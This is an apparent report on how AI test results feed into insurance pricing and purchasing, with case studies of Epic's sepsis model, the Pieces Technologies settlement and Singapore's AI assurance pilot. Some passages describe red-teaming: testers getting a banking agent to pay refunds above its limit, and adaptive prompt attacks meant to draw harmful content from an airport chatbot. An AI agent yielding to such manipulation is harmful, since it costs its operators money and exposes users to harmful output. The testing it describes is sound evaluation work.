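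| Correlation | Effective sample | Upper limit, shortcut | Upper limit, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 0.04 | 1,008 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| 0.2 | 240 | 1.2% | 0.44% |
| 0.74 | 67 | 4.4% | 2.2% |

An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every answer is the same, so the estimate has to come from earlier tests of similar systems. Qiu found that results from ten coding systems predicted how much the scores of a typical other system would vary, usually to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

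Writing more families from the start is better. With 500 families of ten variants and the same correlation of 0.2, the agent still answers only 5,000 questions, but the effective sample is about 1,790 and the shortcut gives a limit of 0.17%. In Qiu's maths tests, the typical error in a score based on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

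A buyer or insurer should therefore ask how many separate situations lie behind a total such as the 5,835 tests for the ElevenLabs certificate.

### When another model marks the answers

Reading 5,000 conversations is expensive, so evaluators often use a second AI model as a grader. If this grader misses one failure in five, the 0.06% limit from a clean test with independent conversations covers only the failures it can detect. The limit for all failures is 0.06% ÷ 0.8, or 0.075%. If the grader instead flagged ten real failures, correcting for the ones it missed would raise the estimated rate from 0.2% to 0.25%, and the expected loss from $80,000 to $100,000.

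The grader may also flag correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of mistake with a formula from 1978. Rewritten for failures, it is:

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the grader wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000, the ten flags imply a true rate of (0.2% − 0.1%) ÷ (80% − 0.1%), or about 0.125%. The expected loss falls to $50,000. If the grader wrongly flags two in 1,000, the estimated true rate is zero, because false alarms alone would explain all ten flags.

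A person can easily remove false alarms by rereading the ten flagged conversations. Missed failures are harder to find, because there would be only two or three among the 4,990 conversations the grader passed. The evaluator can instead mix known failures into the grader's work and count how many it catches. If it catches 40 out of 50, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 66% to 90%. If all ten flags are real failures, this would imply a failure rate between 0.22% and 0.30%, before allowing for chance in which conversations were sampled. The planted failures may also be more obvious than real ones, in which case the test would overstate the grader's detection rate.

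Even after correction, the estimate is imprecise if the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with the inverse square of the formula's denominator, which is the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If that gap falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the margin of error roughly doubles.

Adding graders helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If three graders each missed one failure in five, and their mistakes were independent, fewer than one failure in 100 would get past all three. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth about two independent ones at judging how pairs of sentences relate. Asking the same model again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025)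 found that ten ratings by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings.

### Why an attack success rate is different

In the earlier refund example, testers tried 400 times to get a refund above the agent's limit and succeeded three times, a rate of 0.75%. That rate applies only to conversations in which a customer is trying to cheat the bank, and very few customers do. Multiplying it by all one million conversations a year would therefore give far too high an estimate, 7,500 improper refunds.

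Even for people who are, 0.75% may be the wrong figure. If ten testers made 40 attempts each and three of them eventually succeeded, the success rate is 30% per tester. Kaur argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, each building on the last, has run one trial rather than 100. More skilled testers would also succeed more often against the same agent. Once somebody posts online that the agent will pay $90 twice, people with no skill can do it until the vendor fixes the fault. Like the simulated attacks in Munich Re's white paper, the test can't show how many attempts to expect.

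Attack success rates can also be misleading when an insurer compares vendors. Kaur gives an invented example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once against a new system, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. If the attack instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, the same failure would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The evaluator therefore needs to try its attacks on systems already known to be weak or strong, and report both success rates.

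A successful attack on the banking agent is probably more useful for setting the policy's terms than its price. The insurer could require a daily refund limit for each customer, or cap what it will pay for improper refunds.

### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the premium:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

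Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is the amount of use. The system factor adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the business the agent works in. The accumulation loading is a charge for accumulation risk.

To estimate the probability of a claim, the insurer multiplies the 0.2% failure rate by the share of failures that become claims, which gives four claims per million conversations. If it treated every failure as a claim, with a severity of $20,000, it would get an expected loss of $40 million over the same million conversations. Trout and colleagues recommend using performance evaluations to estimate the probability until claims data improve, but their formula has no separate term for the share of failures that become claims, which is the most uncertain part of the calculation.

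With the right probability and some illustrative factors, the formula works as follows:

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × probability × exposure | | $80,000 |
| System: payment software enforces the refund limit | × 0.90 | $72,000 |
| Sector: banking | × 1.25 | $90,000 |
| Accumulation loading | × 1.10 | $99,000 |
| Profit margin of 10% | ÷ 0.90 | $110,000 |

The insurer has to avoid counting the same thing twice. If the evaluator tested the agent with its refund limit in place, the failure rate already includes the limit's effect, and the 10% discount for the system is a mistake. The sector factor is also a mistake if the $20,000 came from banking claims.

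The most obvious omission is expenses. The premium also has to pay for the broker's commission, claims staff, taxes and the tests themselves. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that AIUC sells its cover on policies from the insurer Beazley, so two companies' costs have to come out of each premium. If the tests cost $21,000 and other expenses take 30% of the premium, the calculation becomes:

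premium = ($99,000 + $21,000) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = $200,000

Adding expenses nearly doubles the price without any change in the agent's risk.

The formula also treats severity as a single number. If 99 claims cost $10,000 each and one costs $1 million, the average is $19,900, close to the figure in the example. At four claims a year, the large claim would arrive about once every 25 years, yet it would account for half of the expected loss. The insurer has to hold capital to pay it, and investors want a return on that capital. Xu and colleagues add a charge for this, based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), another simulation, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover stress losses, expenses and capital costs as well as the expected loss. The multiplier is assumed, not taken from real policies. Trout and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere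 that more variable losses require more capital, but their formula has no separate term for this.

It also leaves out the policy limit and the deductible, which is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears. With the same mix of claims, a $10,000 deductible would eliminate the insurer's payments on all the small claims, and a $500,000 limit would halve its payment on the large one. The average payment would be $5,000 per claim, and the insurer's expected loss would fall from about $80,000 a year to $20,000. Two insurers could therefore agree completely about the agent and still quote very different prices.

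### New tests or old claims

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should base premiums on tests because AI changes too quickly for claims tables to stay current. They note that the length of task an agent can complete on its own is doubling about every four months. A claims table would also average together agents with very different safeguards, whereas a test examines the agent the customer wants to insure.

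They also say that insurers priced commercial nuclear risk accurately by the 1970s despite very little data. But an insurer that inspected the same reactor for decades had time to learn from it, and an AI insurer doesn't have that time.

Insurers that don't test often have no useful claims table either. Insurance Thought Leadership reports that Vouch, Hartford and Hiscox sell technology liability policies with AI additions, priced on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as they would price ordinary software. An insurer can learn more about the banking agent from even a mediocre test than from the vendor's headcount.

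The sceptics reply that nobody has shown that the test results predict claims. Joerg Proeve, an insurance adviser writing in Insurance Thought Leadership, says he hasn't seen a public demonstration of every step from a test result to a frequency of losses to a price. He adds that a hallucination rate changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business using it. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar criticism from Gallagher Re, that current evaluation methods were not designed for underwriting and are unfit for it. Gallagher Re would gain from a larger AI insurance market, but this criticism doesn't obviously help it sell anything.

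Academic researchers have found the same gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that benchmark scores don't track real harm unless someone calibrates them against what happens in use. Of the benchmarks it surveyed, 68% tested only a single exchange with the model, while a bank customer may talk with an agent for ten minutes. Xu and colleagues tested their pricing method on simulated losses and records of coding agents because, they say, closed claims histories for AI agents do not yet exist. No published study appears to link AI test scores to later insurance claims the way Marsh McLennan's studies did for cyber security scores.

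Such a study might not need to be large. If ten agents failed in 0.2% of conversations and ten in 0.4%, and the example's other figures applied to all of them, the first group would have about 40 claims in a year and the second about 80. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. But if claims were as rare as the cyber incidents in Marsh's Bitsight study, the insurers would have to pool their results.

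Until then, the tests are better for comparing agents than for setting the overall level of prices. If two banking agents serve similar customers and make similar kinds of mistakes, the one with twice the failure rate should have about twice the expected loss, even if nobody knows how many failures become claims. But the size of those losses, whether $80,000 and $160,000 or $8,000 and $16,000, is still largely a matter of judgement.

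### After an update or a new use

The estimate applies only to the agent that the evaluator tested. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns in a Mondaq article on monitoring that model updates, new data and changes in users' behaviour can all undo what was true when the policy began. If the vendor switches to a new model halfway through the policy year and the failure rate rises to 0.6%, the expected loss for the year becomes $160,000 instead of $80,000. The confidence interval from the original test does not account for this change, because it measured uncertainty about the old model.

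A new use can do more damage than a worse model. Assume that the bank lets the agent discuss loans, which soon make up 10% of its conversations. It fails in 1% of those, one failure in 100 becomes a claim, and a claim costs $50,000. The overall failure rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.28%, but the loan conversations alone add $500,000 to the expected loss:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $500,000

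The other 900,000 conversations contribute $72,000. An insurer that watched only the average failure rate would see it rise slightly while its expected loss rose sevenfold.

How much the evaluator has to retest depends on what has changed. If customers simply ask more about lost cards and less about fees, the evaluator can reweight the old results, as Munich Re's method does, provided it recorded the failure rate for each topic. If the bank adds loans and leaves the rest of the agent alone, the evaluator can mostly test questions about loans, with some checks that the new instructions haven't disrupted the old answers. A new model could change any answer, so the evaluator should repeat the whole test.

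Retesting gives the insurer a new estimate from the date of the test, but it can't recover the losses since the update. It also adds no information about how many failures become claims. And a retest can easily miss a change. If the failure rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, comparing 5,000 independent conversations before the update with 5,000 after it would fail to detect the increase about four times in ten, at the usual 5% significance level. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 prompts per model. By the same method, detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would require about 18,500 per model.

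Monitoring the live agent would reveal a change sooner. The banking agent has about 19,000 conversations a week, so a grader that detects four failures in five would normally catch around 31 failures a week. If the true failure rate doubled, it would catch around 62. The increase would be obvious despite the missed failures, as long as the grader stayed the same.

The vendor may not want its insurer to see all this, because the insurer could later use the records to dispute a claim. Proeve says insurers also have a reason not to look. He learned at a cyber insurance firm that an insurer may face a claim itself if it finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it. The policy could reduce both problems by stating who reviews the records, how quickly the insurer must report a fault, and when the vendor must switch off the refund tool.

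## The Epic sepsis model: an outside check after purchase

Insurers still lack evidence that an AI system's test results predict its later failures. Hospitals are in a better position, because they usually find out whether a patient had the disease a model predicted. The best-known case is Epic Systems' model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of more than half of US patients, released the model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers published a thorough test in 2021.

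The hospitals had good reasons to want a warning of sepsis. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, early treatment saves lives, and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. The model was also part of software the hospitals already used. It calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

### What the Michigan researchers found

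Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The researchers counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| Measure | What it means | Result |
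|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | How often a stay with sepsis has a higher score than one without | 0.63 (Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83) |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that produced an alert | 33% (843 of 2,552) |
| Alert rate | Share of all stays that produced an alert | 18% (6,971 of 38,455) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that were right | 12% (843 of 6,971) |

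An AUC of 1 means the model ranks every pair of stays correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than a coin toss. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes the result as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time, which readers could easily mistake for the share of patients the model got right. A model that never gave an alert would be right for 93% of stays, because 93% had no sepsis.

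The other figures are more useful to a hospital. The model raised alerts on 18% of stays and missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. That is still better than chance, since alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught only 18% of the cases. Doctors had promptly given antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients the model caught. The hospital would therefore have had to check 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

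### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic had relied on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and between departments. The Michigan team used criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, along with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ damage. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) that a 2023 study using diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83 for the same model, although that study also had different patients.

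Epic had also timed the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at 2:00, and the model's score jumps at 2:15 because antibiotics are one of its inputs. The score is right, but it gives the doctor no new information.

A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals measured how much this mattered. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted every prediction during a stay. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Dutta and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, from the same research for predictions made before any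 treatment.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital would normally do. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

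This is a fair point about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed. The point also doesn't address the criticism of the AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This matches the Michigan data, but Epic didn't mention that finding those patients would have taken 6,971 alerts.

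Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the model, but non-customers did not have that access. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports the researchers' complaint that vendors' performance documents are often confidential and have not been peer-reviewed.

### The second version

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Michigan study appeared four months after the work began, so it can't have prompted the project, though it may have influenced it. Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. A spokesperson said this definition didn't exist when Epic developed the first model. But it came out in 2016, two years before that model's release, so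 Epic had time to test the model against it.

Hospitals can train the new version on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems that had each done this training. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, so the vendor and the outside researchers now roughly agree.

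False alarms are still common. In 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 patients have sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the model catches 25 of them but also flags about 163 patients who don't have sepsis, so only 13% of its alerts are correct. At the other three systems, 20% to 26% are correct.

Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. The new version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that gap. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases.

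The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed widely between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

### A trial that nobody saw

The four health systems were already using the new version when the researchers tested it, so its alerts could have affected the results. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders are part of what makes a patient a sepsis case. A false alarm could therefore be counted as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the health systems adopted the new version, so the effect was probably small.

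Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States, avoided the problem by running a silent trial before deciding whether to use the model. It trained the new version on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then let it score patients between March and August 2024. The software stored the scores but didn't show them to doctors or nurses. Dutta and colleagues afterwards compared the scores for 198,494 visits with three definitions of sepsis:

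| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The last column uses a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms. Every row uses the same patients and model, so changing the sepsis definition alone moved the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. SEP-1 has the highest AUC but not the most reliable alerts, because fewer patients meet its definition and so false alarms outnumber correct ones by a higher ratio.

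The overall AUC also depended on patients who were easy to classify. In two-thirds of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, one in ten had sepsis, and the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

Under Sepsis-3, the new version, unlike the old one, still did about as well when the researchers counted only predictions made before a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues' conclusion that performance didn't decline significantly before doctors recognised sepsis therefore seems too favourable.

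A silent trial can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. One before-and-after study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model, but Dutta and colleagues warn that the hospital may simply have begun to detect milder cases.

### What a buyer can put in the contract

A hospital could make its purchase conditional on a silent trial. It would need to hold the trial early, because Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions silently once their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

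The contract should define the outcome before anyone sees the results, so that the vendor can't choose the definition that gives the best number. For a sepsis model, it could specify the Sepsis-3 definition, exclude predictions made after the first order for a culture, antibiotics or lactate, and count sepsis patients who never received a score as missed. It could also require the model to catch 60% of cases and at least one in five of its alerts to be correct.

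The trial has to be long enough to include enough patients with sepsis. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month and a 4% sepsis rate has 40 cases a month. It would need about 92 cases, or a little over two months, to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within ten percentage points. Doing the same for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients would take almost two years. Small hospitals may have to pool their results with others.

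Subgroup results are still worth requesting, both by patient group and by part of the hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. That gap was much smaller than the difference in AUC between all visits and admissions from the emergency department.

A right to publish would let other hospitals learn from the trial. Wong, Currey and colleagues obtained Epic's accuracy figures for the new version in a Microsoft Teams meeting, which does not inform hospitals that weren't there. The buyer also needs a right to leave. For a model that comes with the hospital's record system, this has to mean a right to switch off the model and stop paying for it while keeping the records.

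Buyers don't always act on published results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the original version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

The bank in the earlier examples could run a silent trial too. The agent would draft answers to real customers' questions while employees continued to reply, and the bank would compare the two sets of answers. This would work well for a single question about a fee but less well for a long conversation, because the customer would be responding to the employee, not the agent.

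### The plan for shared laboratories

Many hospitals don't have the staff for such trials. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) describes health systems that are under pressure to adopt AI but have no formal way to evaluate it. In late 2023, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of health systems, technology companies and others, proposed that a national network of "assurance labs" do the testing. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 labs and said CHAI would publish report cards on the products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*.

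Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* explains how the plan failed. Republican members of Congress and the investment firm a16z objected that Google, Microsoft and other large companies in CHAI could gain influence over which start-ups reached the market. Developers worried about their intellectual property, especially if academic hospitals ran the labs. In October 2024, CHAI's members were still discussing who the labs' customers would be, who would pay and how the labs would disclose conflicts of interest. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two labs would open by the end of the year.

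He now calls the idea a misstep and says it collapsed in early 2025. Hospitals had told CHAI that they needed more help monitoring AI after they bought it than testing it beforehand. One wealthy hospital was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

In May 2025, CHAI did certify something close to a lab, the software company BeeKeeperAI, which would test heart failure models on patient data from two medical schools. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms, marking pivot point for health AI* notes that BeeKeeperAI couldn't test how a model would work at a particular hospital. The Epic case suggests this is a serious limit. A central lab could have discovered that the first version relied on treatment that had already begun, but it couldn't have determined that Michigan should set its alert threshold at 14 for the second version,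 or tested a model that Michigan had yet to train on its own patients.

Federal support has also ended. In October 2025, two senior health officials wrote that the government would not let CHAI act as an unofficial regulator or make taxpayers fund assurance labs. Amazon and Microsoft later left the group. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller lab for models that predict heart disease and related conditions.

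CHAI now mostly publishes guidance. Its list of announcements up to October 1, 2026 includes several playbooks and no new labs. Its September 2025 recommendations with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, include local validation and monitoring, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance in partnership with Coalition for Health AI* (2025). The Joint Commission has since introduced a voluntary certificate. According to Baker Donelson's *AI governance in health care*, the certificate covers how a hospital governs AI, not the individual products.

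### The Pieces settlement

A vendor that exaggerates its product's accuracy can also get into legal trouble. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000.

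*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2024) alleges that Pieces's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. No court ruled on the allegations, and the announcement doesn't include an estimate of the true rate.

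Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law to enforce against B2B clinical health GenAI company* notes that Texas acted under its existing Deceptive Trade Practices Act, without needing a new AI law, even though the company's customers were hospitals. Other vendors that sell to businesses in Texas face the same risk of enforcement.

The advertised rate would have been very hard to prove. By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors to support it with 95% confidence. At five minutes per summary, a clinician would have needed 25,000 hours to check them, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough for a sample of that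 size, but the sampled summaries would still have needed checking.

The settlement involved no payment, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. A hospital therefore can't count on the state to get it compensation for an inaccurate product. The hospital would do better to put the advertised error rate in the contract, along with what counts as a severe error, who checks the summaries and what the vendor owes if the actual rate is higher.

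## Singapore's pilot: testing applications where they are used

While the American plan for shared laboratories was failing in early 2025, Singapore tried the simpler approach of introducing testing firms to companies that already had AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot that February. It published the findings on May 29, according to its *AI Assurance Roundtable* (2025).

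AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 organisations with generative AI applications and 16 testing firms. Some paired up on their own, and the foundation matched the rest. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the others were from eight other jurisdictions. They worked in ten industries, including banking, healthcare and software. Standard Chartered, for example, brought a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients, and Tookitaki brought an assistant for money-laundering investigators. Five of the 17 were vendors with applications meant for business clients.

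The pilot required an outside firm to test a whole application, not just its model, and the application had to be live or about to go live. Twelve of the applications served employees and five served the public. Only three used a model to direct a series of steps, as an agent does, so the pilot is better evidence about testing assistants that write text than about testing agents that issue refunds.

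### From a use case to a test

Each pair had to choose a risk, a way to measure it, a set of inputs for the application and a grader for the outputs. For the bank's agent, the risk could be wrong fees, measured by the share of answers with a wrong fee. The inputs could be 300 questions from the bank's call records, and the grader could be an employee who knows the fees.

Choosing which risks to test took much of the work. Published lists of AI risks are long, and most entries don't apply to a given product. PwC and Standard Chartered began with a full list and ranked each risk for the email tool. Changi Airport and its testers began with what could harm passengers or the airport. AI Verify Foundation considers Changi's approach faster but says it may need more justification afterwards. The pairs spent so long on planning that most ran only a few hundred test cases.

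Two testers could report very different scores for the same agent because they define a familiar measure differently. "Faithfulness", for instance, can mean that the source material supports an answer, or only that it doesn't contradict the answer. If the bank's agent says a replacement card takes five days and the fee schedule doesn't mention delivery, the answer fails under the first definition and passes under the second.

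Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Public benchmarks were adequate for general risks such as abusive language, but they couldn't contain the right answers to questions about a company's own documents. Testers instead labelled old records, had a model write questions from the source documents, or altered real queries. The testing firm Resaro introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic into 100 ordinary queries for Tookitaki's assistant.

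Testers also need to set the correct answers carefully. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes the company's later test of a legal research tool, where small changes to a question could change the correct answer. If the question leaves out a necessary fact, a good answer may be marked wrong.

Some testers underestimate how many test cases they need. To catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence, a tester needs about 92,000 independent prompts. In an article within the main report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000, which would give only a 63% chance of catching it.

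### Changi Airport's chatbot

AskMax answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. It filters each question, looks up airport information, has a language model draft a reply, and checks the reply before sending it. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested the system for different risks.

Paris-based PRISM Eval tried to make AskMax produce harmful content in six categories, including hate and illegal activities. Its software sent about 27,000 prompts and adapted its attacks to the chatbot's replies. A second model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information). A score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack.

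PRISM Eval reports the average number of steps its software needs to get a bad reply. This gives some idea of the effort an attacker would need, but the number depends on the software as well as the chatbot. Public chatbots also had no accepted pass mark, so the airport had to judge the results by its own expectations. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with plain language models, but these lack AskMax's filters and airport data.

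Guardrails AI, a San Francisco firm, simulated more ordinary customers. It looked for false statements, toxic language and over-refusal (declining questions the chatbot has the information to answer). Checking for over-refusal matters because a chatbot could avoid false statements by refusing every question. The firm used the airport's own information to generate about 100 conversations on each topic, then ran them on a copy of the live system. One automated grader split each reply into claims and checked them against the airport's information.

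The foundation calls these samples "statistically robust", which is too strong. By the rule of three, a topic with no failures in 100 independent conversations could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

The airport and Guardrails AI changed their priorities midway after noticing recurring patterns, but the published account doesn't identify the patterns or give failure rates. PRISM Eval's plan included a first test, improvements and a follow-up test. The account doesn't describe what the airport changed or how AskMax performed afterwards.

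### A hospital's report summariser

Changi General Hospital's application summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and uses an American guideline to recommend follow-up. The hospital wanted to use it without having a person check every summary. The hospital had been grading the summaries with an off-the-shelf score but wasn't sure it could trust the results. Such scores may give every fact equal weight, although an error in the number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

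AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) explains how the consulting firm SoftServe tested the steps separately. The hospital first changed its prompt so that the application listed eight facts in a fixed format, including the number and size of the polyps. Medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendations for about 100 old, anonymised reports. SoftServe then wrote code to make three main checks:

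1. Do the application's facts match the experts' facts?
2. Does its recommendation match the experts' recommendation?
3. Does its recommendation follow from its own facts under the guideline?

Together, the checks help locate a fault. If the facts are right and the recommendation is wrong, the application has probably misapplied the guideline. If the facts are wrong and the recommendation follows from them, it has misread the reports.

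SoftServe also found cases where the application got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation. This can happen when several findings support the same recommendation, so an error in one doesn't change it. A test of final answers alone would have counted these cases as successes, even though the same error could harm another patient.

The checking code didn't cover some unusual cases. One of the published findings is also doubtful. The foundation reports that extracting one fact at a time seemed significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once. But the facts extracted one at a time belonged to the answer key, which the test treated as correct by definition.

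The error rates are confidential. SoftServe suggested that the application quote the source text beside each fact and send uncertain cases to a person, but the account doesn't report whether the hospital adopted either idea.

The same method would suit the bank's refund agent. A tester could check which account the agent opened, which fee it found, how it calculated the refund and what command it sent to the payment software. An agent that opens the wrong account may still refund the right amount if both customers paid the same fee.

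### Calibrating an automated grader

Either 13 or 14 of the pairs used a language model as a grader (the main report gives both figures). Someone has to check that the model's grades match an expert's.

At the airport, Guardrails AI compared its graders' decisions with criteria it had discussed with the airport, then adjusted the graders' instructions, taking three or four rounds to get acceptable results. Reviewers then read a sample of conversations from every topic. Ragas, a firm that advised the pilot, recommends that experts write down a reason for each mark, because "fail" alone doesn't help anyone correct the grader.

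The overall rate of agreement between a grader and experts can be misleading. Suppose experts read 200 of the bank agent's answers and find ten wrong. A grader that passes every answer would agree with them 95% of the time but catch none of the errors. The bank needs to know how many of the ten wrong answers the grader caught and how many of the other 190 it wrongly failed. An insurer needs the same two figures to correct a measured failure rate. They should come from answers that nobody used to adjust the grader. The airport account gives neither figure.

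PwC sells tools that use language models as graders. It warns that a grader may be biased if it is built on the same family of models as the application, though it says it hasn't seen this in its own work. Grading with ordinary code avoids this problem when the answer is a number or a name, as in much of the hospital's test.

Even accurate grading can produce a misleading average. Synapxe, Singapore's national health technology agency, had the testing firm AIDX examine a health chatbot, scoring replies from 1 (most harmful) to 5 (safest). AI Verify Foundation's *HealthHub AI Conversational Assistant* (2025) warns that a score of 4.9 could conceal critical risks. For example, if 488 replies score 5 and 12 score 1, the average is 4.9, even though the chatbot fully complied with 12 harmful requests.

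### A fix that broke something else

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into an ongoing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on July 7, 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. That total apparently includes the pilot's 17, because the latest group had 13.

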